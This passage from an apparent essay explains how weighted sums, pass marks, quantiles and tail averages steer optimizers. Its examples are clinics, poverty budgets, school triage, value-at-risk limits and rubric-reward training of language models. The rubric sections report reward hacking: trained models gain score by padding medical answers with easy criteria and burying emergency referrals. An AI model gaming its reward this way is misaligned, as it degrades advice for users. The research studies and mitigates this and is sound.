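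At those scores, one more point takes about 3.3 units at A, B or C, so moving units among the three can't raise the total. A's score also changes gradually with its weight. Raising the weight from 1.9 to 2.1 moves A from 63 to 66, and a weight of about 0.97 gives it 40. A balanced result can still be unequal. Under equal weights, A gets half the score of B and C because each point at A takes twice as many units as the same point at B or C.

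A designer can judge which case applies from the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible outcomes in which no component can rise unless another falls. With two components, the frontier is the outer edge of the region of feasible outcomes on a graph. Outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights, and maximizing the sum means sliding that line as far outward as it can go while still touching the region.

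- If the edge bulges outward, the line touches it at one point, and that point moves gradually as the weights change. The recommender in the previous section had an edge like this, which is why the sum of its four attributes peaked when all four were equal.
- If the edge is straight, the line touches it at one end or, for one exact ratio of weights, along its whole length. The trade-off between A and the two middle clinics is of this kind.
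- If the edge has a dent in it, the line rests on the points on either side and never touches the outcomes inside.

Dents arise when splitting a resource wastes some of it. Suppose two clinics share a surgeon. Full-time work at one clinic brings it to 100 and leaves the other at 0, while dividing each week between them loses time to travel and brings each to 45. No weights make the divided week best, because its weighted sum is 45 times the combined weight, while assigning the surgeon full time to whichever clinic has the larger weight yields at least 50 times the combined weight. If dividing the week brought each clinic to 60, it would have the highest weighted sum as long as the weights were close enough to equal. The authority could alternate the surgeon by month, for an average of 50 at each clinic, but that helps only if patients can wait a month.

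*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) presents the standard result that varying the weights recovers every point on a frontier that bulges outward, but only the extremes of one that curves inward. It therefore calls the method problematic for anyone who does not already know the frontier's shape. Trying more weights does not solve this, according to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), which compares methods for deciding where to put material in a structure that should be both light and stiff. Such a problem can have several families of locally optimal designs. Each family's frontier may bulge outward, but the overall frontier consists of pieces from different families and can have dents where they meet.

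### Weights as controls

In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley apply the same result to AI. They respond to researchers who had argued that a single reward number can represent several goals through a weighted combination. They point out that no choice of weights would lead an agent to certain policies, one of which may be the best compromise. Even where suitable weights exist, they can be hard to find. In their work on agents that should avoid side effects, tuning a single combined reward to get a safe policy was sometimes much harder and slower than working with separate rewards. They propose giving the agent each reward separately, along with a function that expresses the user's preferences over the results, and accept that this usually takes more computation.

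Some results from language models also suggest that weights are unreliable controls. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. With GRPO and fixed weights, lowering the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.25 left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 83.7 percent compared with 83.2, and shortened answers only from 701 to 650 tokens.

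Lu and colleagues attribute the weakness of fixed weights to two causes: the frontier of best trade-offs is non-convex, and models learn some objectives much sooner than others, so a fixed weight keeps pushing the model to improve on an objective that has little room left to improve. They adjusted the reward during training according to whether the model was reaching new trade-offs. In the accuracy-focused setting, this gave 85.0 percent accuracy with 619 tokens, a higher accuracy with fewer tokens than fixed weights gave. In the evenly weighted setting, it slightly lowered accuracy.

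The second explanation has more direct evidence behind it. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for what a small training step does to each objective. If the model draws answers at random and scores each one by a combined reward s, then a step of size η changes the average of objective m by approximately

η × Cov(rₘ, s).

The covariance is positive if answers that do well on objective m also tend to have a high combined reward. For a weighted sum with weights λⱼ, it equals the sum of λⱼ × Cov(rₘ, rⱼ) over all the objectives. Suppose that accuracy has a covariance of 0.10 with itself, −0.08 with brevity and −0.04 with clarity. With every weight equal to 1, the sum is −0.02, so training makes the model less accurate even though accuracy is one of the objectives. Doubling the weight on accuracy makes the sum positive. But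 the covariances depend on the model's current answers, so a weight that protects accuracy early in training may fail to do so later.

Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining the three objectives. On the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, every method that learned anything improved brevity and clarity at the expense of accuracy. On Qwen3-1.7B, also a small model, only the fixed weighted sum did. Their own method raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls too low. On competition mathematics, it reached a final accuracy of 43.5 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for the sum. Easy objectives can crowd out hard ones under many rules. The sum seems to be among the more vulnerable, but the choice of model also matters a good deal.

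### A training experiment on medical advice

A rubric reward may have thirty components instead of three. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the source of the earlier medical example of redistribution gaming, probably contains the most thorough test of how a weighted sum affects such a reward and whether the sum is to blame.

The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO for 300 steps. Each step used 64 medical questions, with eight answers per question. Each question had its own rubric, usually with 20 to 30 criteria. They repeated each main run with three random seeds. They used one AI judge for the reward and another, from a different company, to evaluate the results.

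They measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' held-out criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Under the weighted sum, the smaller model gained coverage but lost more than half of its appropriateness. All three seeds ended between 24.3 and 28.4 on appropriateness, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early. In a repeat of the smaller model's runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps.

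The trained model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in a long answer.

### What one more criterion pays

The incentive follows from the same derivative that gave the exchange rate. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model's answer satisfies criterion i, wᵢ the criterion's weight and W the total weight. If all the weights are positive, the expected reward under a weighted sum is Σ wᵢpᵢ / W, so

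∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = wᵢ / W.

With fixed weights, improving one part of an answer adds the same amount to the reward however good or bad the rest is. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, also point out that quite different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward under a sum. An answer with the right decision may get the same reward as one that has a few extra reminders instead, so training would not favor either one.

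Now divide the criteria into groups, and let a group with total weight Wₖ count only if the answer satisfies all of its criteria. If the criteria are independent, the chance of satisfying a group is the product of its members' probabilities. For a criterion i in group k, the payment becomes

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / W) × the product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group.

Suppose a rubric has 30 criteria of weight 1, and one group contains a correct decision about urgency and two routine reminders. The model gets the decision right 20 percent of the time and includes each reminder 60 percent of the time. Under the sum, the expected score rises at a rate of 1/30, or 0.033, with the probability of satisfying any one of the three criteria. Under grouping, the rate is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for the decision and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.012 for each reminder. Within a group, the score therefore rises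 fastest when the model improves on the criteria it satisfies least often.

This only partly changes the incentive. If the decision were ten times as hard to improve as a reminder, the optimizer would still gain more per unit of effort from the reminder, which adds a third as much to the score for a tenth of the effort. Criteria are also rarely independent, and the paper describes its derivation as an argument about the objective, not a proof of where training will end.

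### Changing the aggregation and changing other things

Each of the paper's controls keeps the medical questions and the training method and changes one other thing. All the figures are for the smaller model. Each is an average over three seeds, except the figure for the untrained model.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
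| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Length, the most obvious explanation, seems to account for little of the drop in appropriateness. Halving the maximum length made answers 42 percent shorter but recovered only about one point. The researchers also tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from duplicates and formatting, and turned criteria that called for needless tests into penalties, but appropriateness did not improve. Each criterion still added a fixed amount to the score, and the model still met the easy ones.

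Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Asking the judge to read the whole list and give a single holistic score from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7. ProRubric, the rebuilt reward described in the first section, groups the criteria, rewrites each group as a short description and adds the clauses against harm. It recovered 10.8 points at slightly higher coverage than the other rewards in the table. On the larger model, the holistic reward reached 47.6, ProRubric 45.8 and the sum 29.5.

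The all-or-nothing rule does not appear to explain the improvement, since a version of ProRubric with four levels of credit per group did about as well as the binary one, scoring 36.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on coverage. The better rewards all avoid scoring a criterion alone and adding it to the rest. The holistic score does this by having the judge set the exchange rates between criteria, so the designer can no longer read them off a list of weights.

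Putting every criterion into a single group gave 36.9 on appropriateness but only 33.5 on coverage. With this grouping, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets, and GRPO learns nothing from such sets. Larger groups of criteria protect more against substitution, but they can leave the optimizer with little to learn from.

The researchers also tried a penalty for moving away from the untrained model. At the strongest setting, the sum's appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but its coverage fell back to 28.4, so the model had mostly stopped learning. At a milder setting, appropriateness remained at 27.9 with the sum but reached 48.0 with ProRubric, which had coverage of 30.5. This comparison favours ProRubric, though its lead at the strongest setting was 4.3 points, and the researchers had predicted at least 5.

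### Where the case against the sum weakens

Every model trained by reinforcement learning in this experiment scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained model, whatever the aggregation. ProRubric still adds the groups together, so material that helps with one group can make up for failure in another, and the model trained with it wrote answers three times as long as the untrained model's. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers did better on the medical measures, scoring 66.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on coverage. Each example was the best of six by rubric score, so mild selection on a rubric did not ruin the examples. But the fine-tuned models did worse on other measures, and the larger one lost 12 points on a hard science test.

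The size of the loss also depends on which judge is used. The main judge agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure). With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points. A third judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as the main judge but scored them all much lower.

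The sum did less harm in other fields than in medicine, and it helped in writing. The researchers scored answers to 200 prompts in each field on whether they addressed the request first, suited the user, avoided padding and separated fact from uncertainty. Under the sum, the score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric raised the writing score more, by 24.3 points. The researchers have no firm explanation for the sum's improvement in writing, but they suggest that models may work new material into a story, whereas they would add it to the end of medical advice.

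In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. The science criteria require steps such as deriving a particular energy, so the model cannot satisfy them by mentioning a term. Changing the aggregation alone therefore matters less when each criterion already requires substantive steps.

The sum also beat ProRubric on ResearchQA, a test that rewards broad coverage of the scholarly literature, by 62.9 to 61.1 on the smaller model and 65.8 to 64.9 on the larger. ProRubric tended to summarize the main methods and leave out niche ones. If a reader wants as many relevant items as possible, and each item is useful without the others, adding a fixed amount to the score for each item reasonably describes what the reader values.

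### Missing criteria or a bad sum

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already found the same reversal and explained it differently. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics, also with a weighted sum, and compared it with the untrained version. When a strong judge supplied the medical reward, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, but the same judges, without the rubric, preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall.

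They attribute this to what the rubrics left out. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 percent depended on the answer being correct or avoiding something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

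This account is plausible, but Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and they ran only one seed per configuration. They also note that the effects were smaller on HealthBench, whose criteria are more balanced, with 76.1 percent of the weight on inclusion. That comparison adds little support, because they did not retrain the model for HealthBench, and the judges who found a smaller drop in overall quality there saw no rubric. The balance of its criteria therefore cannot explain the smaller drop.

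*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes the diagnosis because grouping the same criteria recovers a third of the loss. If the same incomplete rubric does less damage under another rule, its incompleteness cannot be the whole explanation. But two thirds of the loss remained, and another experiment in the paper supports Mahmoud and colleagues. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, which asked the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the sum otherwise unchanged, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as large a gain as grouping produced. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1.

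The new criterion rewards nearly the same things that the physicians' criteria check, so some of that gain may come from optimizing for the test itself. It also carried far more weight than an ordinary criterion, between a sixth and a third of the new total. Its advantage depends on which judge does the scoring. By the third judge's scores, grouping added about 8 points and the new criterion added fewer than 4.

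The two explanations are compatible, as the four-clinic example shows. With D left out of the objective, any rule that rewarded the other three clinics ruined D, and counting all four with equal weights ruined A. The model can still trade away the missing criteria after a designer adds them, but only regrouping the old criteria does nothing about harms that none of them measures.

Other papers address each half of the problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) keeps the criteria but records which ones depend on others, on the grounds that a flat sum treats a rubric as an unordered checklist.

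Grouping may also make judging harder. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that a stronger panel unanimously refused. In 36.0 percent of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some. Grouping makes every criterion part of a multi-part requirement, so a weak judge could award much of the partial credit that the rule was meant to withhold. The stronger of the two training judges made about a seventh as many mistakes, with nearly the same proportion of each type.

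## Counting successes and using quantiles

Public bodies set pass marks for people and institutions, like the pass mark in an all-or-nothing group of criteria. They report how many pupils read at the expected level, how many households have incomes above the poverty line, or how many patients start treatment within 18 weeks. A threshold count like this changes only when a component crosses the mark. If the mark is 50, the count stays the same when one clinic rises from 10 to 45 or another falls from 95 to 55.

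A quantile objective, such as the median, depends only on the score at one rank. Clinics below that rank can lose everything without lowering the objective, and clinics above it can fall to the score at that rank. Among four clinics, the second-lowest score is at least 50 exactly when at least three clinics reach 50. Maximizing a quantile therefore means finding the highest threshold that a fixed number of clinics can reach, whereas counting successes sets the threshold in advance and maximizes how many clinics reach it.

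### Three clinics out of four

Suppose the health authority sets the pass mark at 50. Only C and D pass now. Bringing B, C and D to exactly 50 takes 250 of the 436 units. A would need another 200, but only 186 remain, so at most three clinics can pass.

The count gives the optimizer no reason to prefer any particular use of the 186 units. It could use them to raise A to 46.5, use them to raise the other clinics further, or leave them unspent while A falls to 0. The count does not determine which clinic fails either, since A, B and C could all pass with 400 units, leaving D at 36. But an optimizer that starts with the gains that take the fewest units will reach A last, and if it has any other use for the spare units, however trivial, it has no reason to leave them with A.

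The result depends heavily on the pass mark. Raising all four clinics by one point takes 9 units, so 436 units can bring every clinic to 48.4. With a pass mark of 48, the best count is four, which requires A to score at least 48. With a pass mark of 50, there aren't enough units for all four to pass, and A, the clinic for which the mark is hardest to meet, can score 0.

Now suppose the authority maximizes the second-lowest score instead. The optimizer can ignore one clinic, and it saves the most by ignoring A. Raising the other three together by one point takes 5 units, so the whole budget brings each of them to 87.2 and leaves A at 0. The quantile is harsher on A than the count, under which leaving A at 46.5 ties with leaving it at 0. The quantile rises with every unit moved from A to the other three, so the only best allocation leaves A at 0.

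### How a poverty target directs a budget

Economists have studied the same problem in anti-poverty policy. Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, asked how a government should spend a fixed sum if it wants to minimize a given measure of poverty. In their model, the government can pay any amount to any poor person but cannot take money from one. Let z be the poverty line, yᵢ the income of poor person i, and n the size of the whole population. One well-known family of measures is

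P_α = (1/n) × Σ ((z − yᵢ)/z)^α,

where the sum runs over the poor. The term in brackets is a person's shortfall as a fraction of the line, and α determines how much more a large shortfall counts than a small one. At α = 0, every poor person counts as 1, and the measure is the headcount, the share of the population that is poor. At α = 1, it is the poverty gap, which adds up the shortfalls. At α = 2, it adds up their squares.

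Bourguignon and Fields prove three propositions about the best use of a budget too small to end poverty:

- Under the headcount, or any α below 1, the money goes to the richest of the poor and lifts as many of them as possible to the line.
- Under any α above 1, the money goes to the poorest and raises them to a common income that is still below the line.
- Under the poverty gap, all divisions of the money are equally good, as long as none of it goes to people above the line or lifts anyone past it.

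The pattern comes from the exponent α, because giving one more dollar to a person with a relative shortfall of g lowers the measure in proportion to α × g^(α − 1). At α = 2, this effect is proportional to the shortfall, so a dollar lowers the measure most when it goes to the poorest person. At α = 1, the effect is the same for everyone below the line. At α = ½, the effect grows as the shortfall shrinks, so a dollar has the largest effect when it goes to someone nearly at the line. The headcount has no such derivative, because a dollar changes it only by moving someone across the line, and the people nearest the line are the cheapest to move.

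Amartya Sen proposed an index that combines the number of poor people with the depth and inequality of their poverty:

S = H[I + (1 − I)G].

H is the headcount, I is the average shortfall among the poor as a fraction of the poverty line, and G is the Gini coefficient of their incomes, a measure of inequality that is 0 when they all have the same income. Bourguignon and Fields test the Sen index on a population of 100 with a poverty line of 20 dollars. Ten people are poor: one has 10 cents, eight have 10 dollars each, and one has 19.90 dollars. The budget is 10.10 dollars, exactly enough to lift two people to the line. The table compares three ways to spend it. The Sen index values are theirs, and the other columns follow from the formulas above.

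| Who gets the money | People still poor | Lowest income | Poverty gap | Squared gap (α = 2) | Sen index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | $0.10 | .0500 | .0299 | .0589 |
| The poorest first | 10 | $10.02 | .0450 | .0224 | .0494 |
| The richest of the poor first | 8 | $0.10 | .0450 | .0274 | .0493 |
| Some of each | 9 | $10.01 | .0450 | .0225 | .0450 |

The third row, which leaves the poorest person with 10 cents, is best by the headcount. The second row is best by the squared gap and the fourth by the Sen index, while the poverty gap is the same for all three. A government that wanted only to "reduce poverty" would therefore have to choose a measure before it could decide whom to pay.

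The headcount would lead to worse results without the ban on taking money from the poor. After the payments in the third row, seven people still have 10 dollars each. Taking 10 dollars from each of three of them and giving it to three others would lift three people to the line and cut the number of poor from eight to five, but it would leave three people with nothing. Clinic A has no such protection, because the optimizer may reallocate the old units as well as the new ones.

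### When crossing the line matters in itself

A mixture is best under the Sen index because the index falls sizeably when someone crosses the poverty line, however close to it they already were. Lifting the person with 19.90 dollars costs 10 cents and reduces the headcount by a tenth. Lifting the next person would take the rest of the budget, which lowers the index more if it goes to the poorest. Bourguignon and Fields trace the sizeable fall at the line to Sen's assumption that poverty equals the poverty gap when all the poor have the same income, which looks like a mere normalization in his derivation.

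A reward for crossing a threshold can be reasonable. Fields and Bourguignon (1997), in *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures, and Optimal Transfers*, defend it with Adam Smith's example of a respectable day-labourer, who would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Someone a penny short of the shirt's price still can't buy it. Fields and Bourguignon conclude that poverty involves two losses, one from being poor at all and one from being further below the poverty line, and that the headcount measures only the first.

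Their solution is to add a fixed loss for everyone below the line to a measure that also increases with the shortfall. They consider measures that add up a separate loss for each person, and in which a dollar matters more the poorer the recipient is. They show that, among these, dividing the budget between the top and the bottom of the poor can be optimal only under a measure with a fixed loss. They also observe that once the remaining money can't lift anyone else over the line, how it is spent doesn't affect a headcount, just as the use of the 186 spare units didn't affect the clinic count. Under a measure with both losses, the remainder would go to the poorest.

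This seems a better model for most targets than a pure count. The designer has to decide how many points of ordinary improvement a crossing is worth, which is awkward, but a pure count implicitly gives ordinary improvement no value.

### Schools and the pupils near the mark

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required American states to test pupils in reading and mathematics and to report the share of each school's pupils who scored "proficient". Schools that repeatedly missed their targets faced sanctions. A school could respond by removing weak pupils from the tested pool or by concentrating its teaching on pupils near the proficiency mark. Researchers call the second practice educational triage.

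Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, model a school's decision. A pupil's score is the sum of ability a, extra teaching e and random error. The pupil passes by scoring at least t. Each unit of extra teaching costs the school c, and Ψ is the penalty for the number of pupils who fail. If f is the probability density of the error, a little more teaching for one pupil reduces the penalty at the rate

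Ψ′ × f(t − e − a).

The school gives a pupil extra teaching only if this benefit can cover the cost c. The density f is small when a pupil is far above or below the pass mark, so the school may ignore pupils who will almost certainly pass or almost certainly fail. Among those it does help, the weakest get the most teaching because they have the furthest to go. A higher pass mark never hurts the most able and may help them, since fewer of them are sure to pass, but it may lead the school to ignore more of the least able.

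To test this, Neal and Schanzenbach used scores from the Chicago public schools. One group of fifth-graders took the Illinois state test in 2001, when little depended on it, and the next year's group took it in 2002, when it counted under the new law. Both groups had taken a low-stakes version of the test in third grade. Neal and Schanzenbach divided pupils into tenths by their third-grade scores and used the 2001 group to predict how each pupil in the 2002 group would have done without the law. They estimated the law's effect as the difference between actual and predicted scores.

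| Tenth of pupils by third-grade score | Estimated effect on fifth-grade scores |
|---|---|
| Lowest | Mathematics down by about 0.04 standard deviations, no gain in reading |
| Second | No evidence of a gain |
| Third to ninth | Gains in both subjects |
| Sixth (the largest gain) | Mathematics up by more than 0.13 standard deviations, reading by just under 0.1 |
| Highest | Mixed evidence |

Pupils in the lowest two tenths had less than a 10 percent chance of reaching either standard. The law also set a target of 100 percent proficiency by 2014, but this may have done little to protect them, because a school could expect most of its current pupils to have left long before then.

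An earlier Chicago reform produced a similar pattern. From 1996, the district put elementary schools on probation mainly according to how many of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Fifth-graders in the middle of the achievement range gained about an extra month of progress, while those at both ends gained nothing or fell back. Sixth-graders also had to reach a second, much lower cutoff or attend summer school. Even pupils in the lowest tenth had almost a 20 percent chance of reaching it in either subject. Sixth-graders gained more than fifth-graders in every tenth, with some sign of improvement even in the lowest. This fits the prediction that schools give weaker pupils more help when the cutoff is within their reach, although sixth-graders also had their own reason to work harder.

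The Chicago evidence is fairly strong on who gained but weaker on why. The pattern disappeared when Neal and Schanzenbach compared two later groups who had both taken the test under the law, which makes a pre-existing trend less likely. But they had no direct measure of what teachers did, and a curriculum change that suited average pupils could have produced the same results. Pupils in the third tenth also gained after the 1996 reform, even though fewer than 5 percent of them would have been expected to pass, so schools were not helping only those on the verge of passing. The direct evidence of triage comes from case studies and a Maryland newspaper report, in which a school staff member recalled an instruction to "cross off the kids who would never pass".

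### Whether triage is common

Other researchers have looked for the same effect elsewhere, and several did not find it. Ballou and Springer (2009), in *Achievement Trade-Offs and No Child Left Behind*, used more than two million pupil records from seven states. They compared the same grade in years when it did and did not count, which was possible because states could choose which grades counted in the law's early years. In every state but Idaho, the scores came from a separate diagnostic test with no official consequences, so coaching for the state test should have affected the results less.

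They found a modest shift in gains from pupils somewhat above the middle to pupils somewhat below it. The lowest scorers mostly did not suffer, and in the higher grades they seem to have benefited. In third grade, however, pupils at every level gained less when the test counted. The shift was strongest in schools at least risk of missing their targets, the opposite of what the incentive predicts, though the researchers suspected they had measured the risk badly. The published version, *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?* (2017), generally finds no evidence that pupils near the standard gained at the expense of those far below it.

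Springer (2008), in *The influence of an NCLB accountability plan*, found that the threat of sanctions was associated with larger gains for pupils below the standard in failing schools, and that these gains did not harm high performers. *Status versus growth*, which follows pupils in North Carolina over ten years, found little or no evidence that failing schools ignored pupils far below the standard. Randy Reback's study of Texas had more mixed results. According to Eduwonkette (2008), in *Madame Secretary Demands Triage, Randy Reback Delivers*, it found that schools directed mathematics resources to particular pupils but also made broad changes that helped very low achievers.

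One reason for the disagreement may be that many schools had slack. Ballou and Springer point out that trade-offs are inevitable only if a school is already getting as much as it can from its resources. If a new target makes everyone work harder, pupils near the mark can gain without anyone else losing. The clinic optimizer has no such slack, so its trade-offs are harsher than those in most real institutions.

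The difficulty of the standard probably explains more. *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage* (Lauen and Gaddis, 2016) found that the gap between low achievers and pupils near grade level widened when North Carolina made its mathematics standard harder in 2006 and its reading standard harder in 2008. *Measure for Measure* found that teachers in a large urban district focused on pupils closest to proficiency, and that the difficulty of the standard affected whether weaker or stronger pupils gained most. On this reading, Chicago had a demanding standard and many pupils with little chance of meeting it, while schools with easier standards or better-prepared pupils had fewer children to give up on.

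A state could add more thresholds, and by spring 2007 seventeen states gave schools partial credit for pupils who passed lower ones. If the health authority gave half a credit for reaching 25 and a full credit for reaching 50, the best possible total would be 3.5, and achieving it would require every clinic to score at least 25. With enough thresholds, the count becomes a sum of scores, with a sum's weaknesses. Neal and Schanzenbach note that even rewarding every point gained does not guarantee that every pupil gets help, unless each further point for the same pupil takes more effort than the last.

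They prefer, with reservations, to reward schools for each pupil's progress from their starting point. Under a common standard, teachers who take on disadvantaged pupils have to work harder for the same result, so they have a reason to leave. Progress measures remove that penalty but are noisier. They also depend on the test's scale, because the scores alone don't establish that a ten-point gain means the same at the bottom as at the top.

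### Why a limit on losses can make the worst losses larger

Financial firms apply a pass mark to possible futures when they limit a portfolio's value at risk, which is the loss that the portfolio has only a given probability, such as 5 percent, of exceeding over a given period. At 5 percent, the limit requires wealth to stay above a set level in at least 95 percent of those futures, but it doesn't restrict how large the losses can be in the rest.

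Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how an investor behaves under such a limit. An example with three possible futures illustrates the result. An investor starts with 100 and can buy claims that each pay 1 in one of them.

| Future | Probability | Price of a claim that pays 1 | Price divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 75% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
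| Poor | 20% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Worst | 5% | 0.15 | 3.00 |

Wealth in the worst future costs the most relative to its probability, because everyone wants money when markets have collapsed. If the investor maximizes the expected logarithm of final wealth, the best plan is to spend the 100 in proportion to the probabilities, with 75 on the good future, 20 on the poor one and 5 on the worst. Final wealth is then 125, 80 or 33.3, respectively.

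Now a regulator requires the investor to have at least 100 in 95 percent of cases. The investor must raise wealth in the poor future to 100, which costs 25 instead of 20, and take the extra 5 from the other two futures. The requirement doesn't cover the worst future, so the investor divides the remaining 75 between the good and worst futures in the old ratio of 15 to 1. Final wealth becomes 117.2 in the good future, 100 in the poor one and 31.3 in the worst. Losses are now rarer, but the worst loss has grown from 66.7 to 68.8.

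The general argument is similar. Without a limit, the investor chooses wealth W in each future so that

u′(W) = y × ξ,

where u′ is the extra utility from a little more wealth, ξ is the price divided by the probability, and y is a number that makes the plan fit the budget. The limit forces the investor to hold more in the middling futures, and y has to rise to pay for it. Since u′ falls as wealth rises, a higher y means less wealth in every future that the investor does not insure, including all the worst ones. The investor leaves these uninsured because they are the most expensive to insure, and the limit permits exactly 5 percent of them. For a standard class of utility functions and a simple market, Basak and Shapiro prove that the expected loss in these futures is at least as large as it would be with no limit at all.

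Such a limit can still be useful. *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, 2002) modelled a market in which some investors face one. The limit usually made prices less volatile and severe losses less likely, but it sometimes made extreme losses more likely, especially when the permitted probability of a loss was high or investors consumed much of their wealth. In very bad conditions, the investors subject to the limit took large risks because only a big gain could bring them back above the required level of wealth.

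### Averaging the worst outcomes

A designer can replace the quantile with expected shortfall, which is the average outcome in the worst tail, such as the worst 5 percent of futures. If a result in that tail gets worse, the average falls, so the optimizer can no longer ignore it.

Basak and Shapiro propose a closely related rule that limits the present value of losses below a set level. In the example, the investor's expected losses below 100 under the value-at-risk limit have a present value of 10.3 (0.15 × 68.8). The last row of the table gives the best plan for an investor who may lose the same total amount but can distribute the losses freely.

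| Rule | Good future | Poor future | Worst future |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 125 | 80 | 33.3 |
| Value-at-risk limit | 117.2 | 100 | 31.3 |
| Limit on expected losses | 117.2 | 95 | 39.6 |

The investor accepts a small loss in the poor future to make the loss in the worst one much smaller. This plan would fail the value-at-risk limit, because wealth is below 100 in a quarter of cases, but most people would surely prefer it. Basak and Shapiro prove that wealth in the worst futures is higher under their rule than with no limit. They also report that, for reasonable parameter values, expected losses can be several times as large under a value-at-risk limit as under their rule.

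The advantage depends on the investor disliking risk. A trader who keeps the gains and passes on part of the losses may want to gamble when things go badly. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (2017) argues that limits on value at risk and on expected shortfall are both ineffective against investors who seek risk when they are losing. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* (2020) also finds the two kinds of limit equivalent for an institution whose objective rewards risk over some range of outcomes, so a better limit cannot fully make up for such an objective.

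For the clinics, expected shortfall over the worst half is the average of the two lowest scores. In the quantile's solution, A scores 0 and the other three score 87.2. Raising A by one point takes 4 units, which lowers each of the others by 0.8. The average of the two lowest scores rises, because A gains 1 point and the second-lowest clinic loses only 0.8. Each further point also raises the average until the scores are equal, so all four clinics end at 48.4.

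This protection is conditional because the rule still adds up scores within the tail. If each point at A took 6 units instead of 4, raising A by one point would lower each of the others by 1.2. That would reduce the average of the two lowest scores, so the optimizer would leave A at 0. A tail of two clinics protects A only as long as a point at A takes fewer units than a point at all three of the others combined. Widening the tail also removes the protection. Even at 4 units per point, the average of the three lowest scores counts A's gain of 1 against two losses of 0.8, so A again ends at 0. The authority therefore has to check the width of the tail against the units needed to raise each clinic's score.

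### Passes and tails in training language models

Developers often train language models on questions that a program marks right or wrong, and the total reward is then a threshold count. An answer with one slip in the last line earns the same as a blank page. GRPO, the training method described earlier, adds a second flat region, because it learns nothing from a question when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. If the model writes eight answers and gets each one right with probability p, the chance that the group is mixed is

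1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

The chance that a group of eight answers includes both successes and failures is 99 percent when p, the chance that a single answer succeeds, is one half, but only about 8 percent when p is 1 percent or 99 percent. Most of the training signal therefore comes from questions of medium difficulty, just as most of the gains in Chicago went to pupils in the middle of the attainment range. When all eight answers to a very hard question fail, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cannot help.

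This can be a sensible use of computing power, since a model may learn little from a question that is far too hard for it. It becomes a problem if the hard questions are the ones that matter, or if they come mostly from one subject or one group of users. The average score can then rise without any improvement on those questions.

Expected shortfall, an apparent remedy for this neglect, can make it worse when answers are marked only right or wrong. Suppose a developer maximizes the average reward of the worst quarter of a model's answers to each question. If the model fails a question 30 percent of the time, the worst quarter consists entirely of failures, and reducing the failure rate to 29 percent leaves the average unchanged. If it fails 10 percent of the time, the worst quarter includes some successes, and any reduction in failures raises the average. The objective therefore concentrates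 on questions the model already answers correctly more than three quarters of the time.

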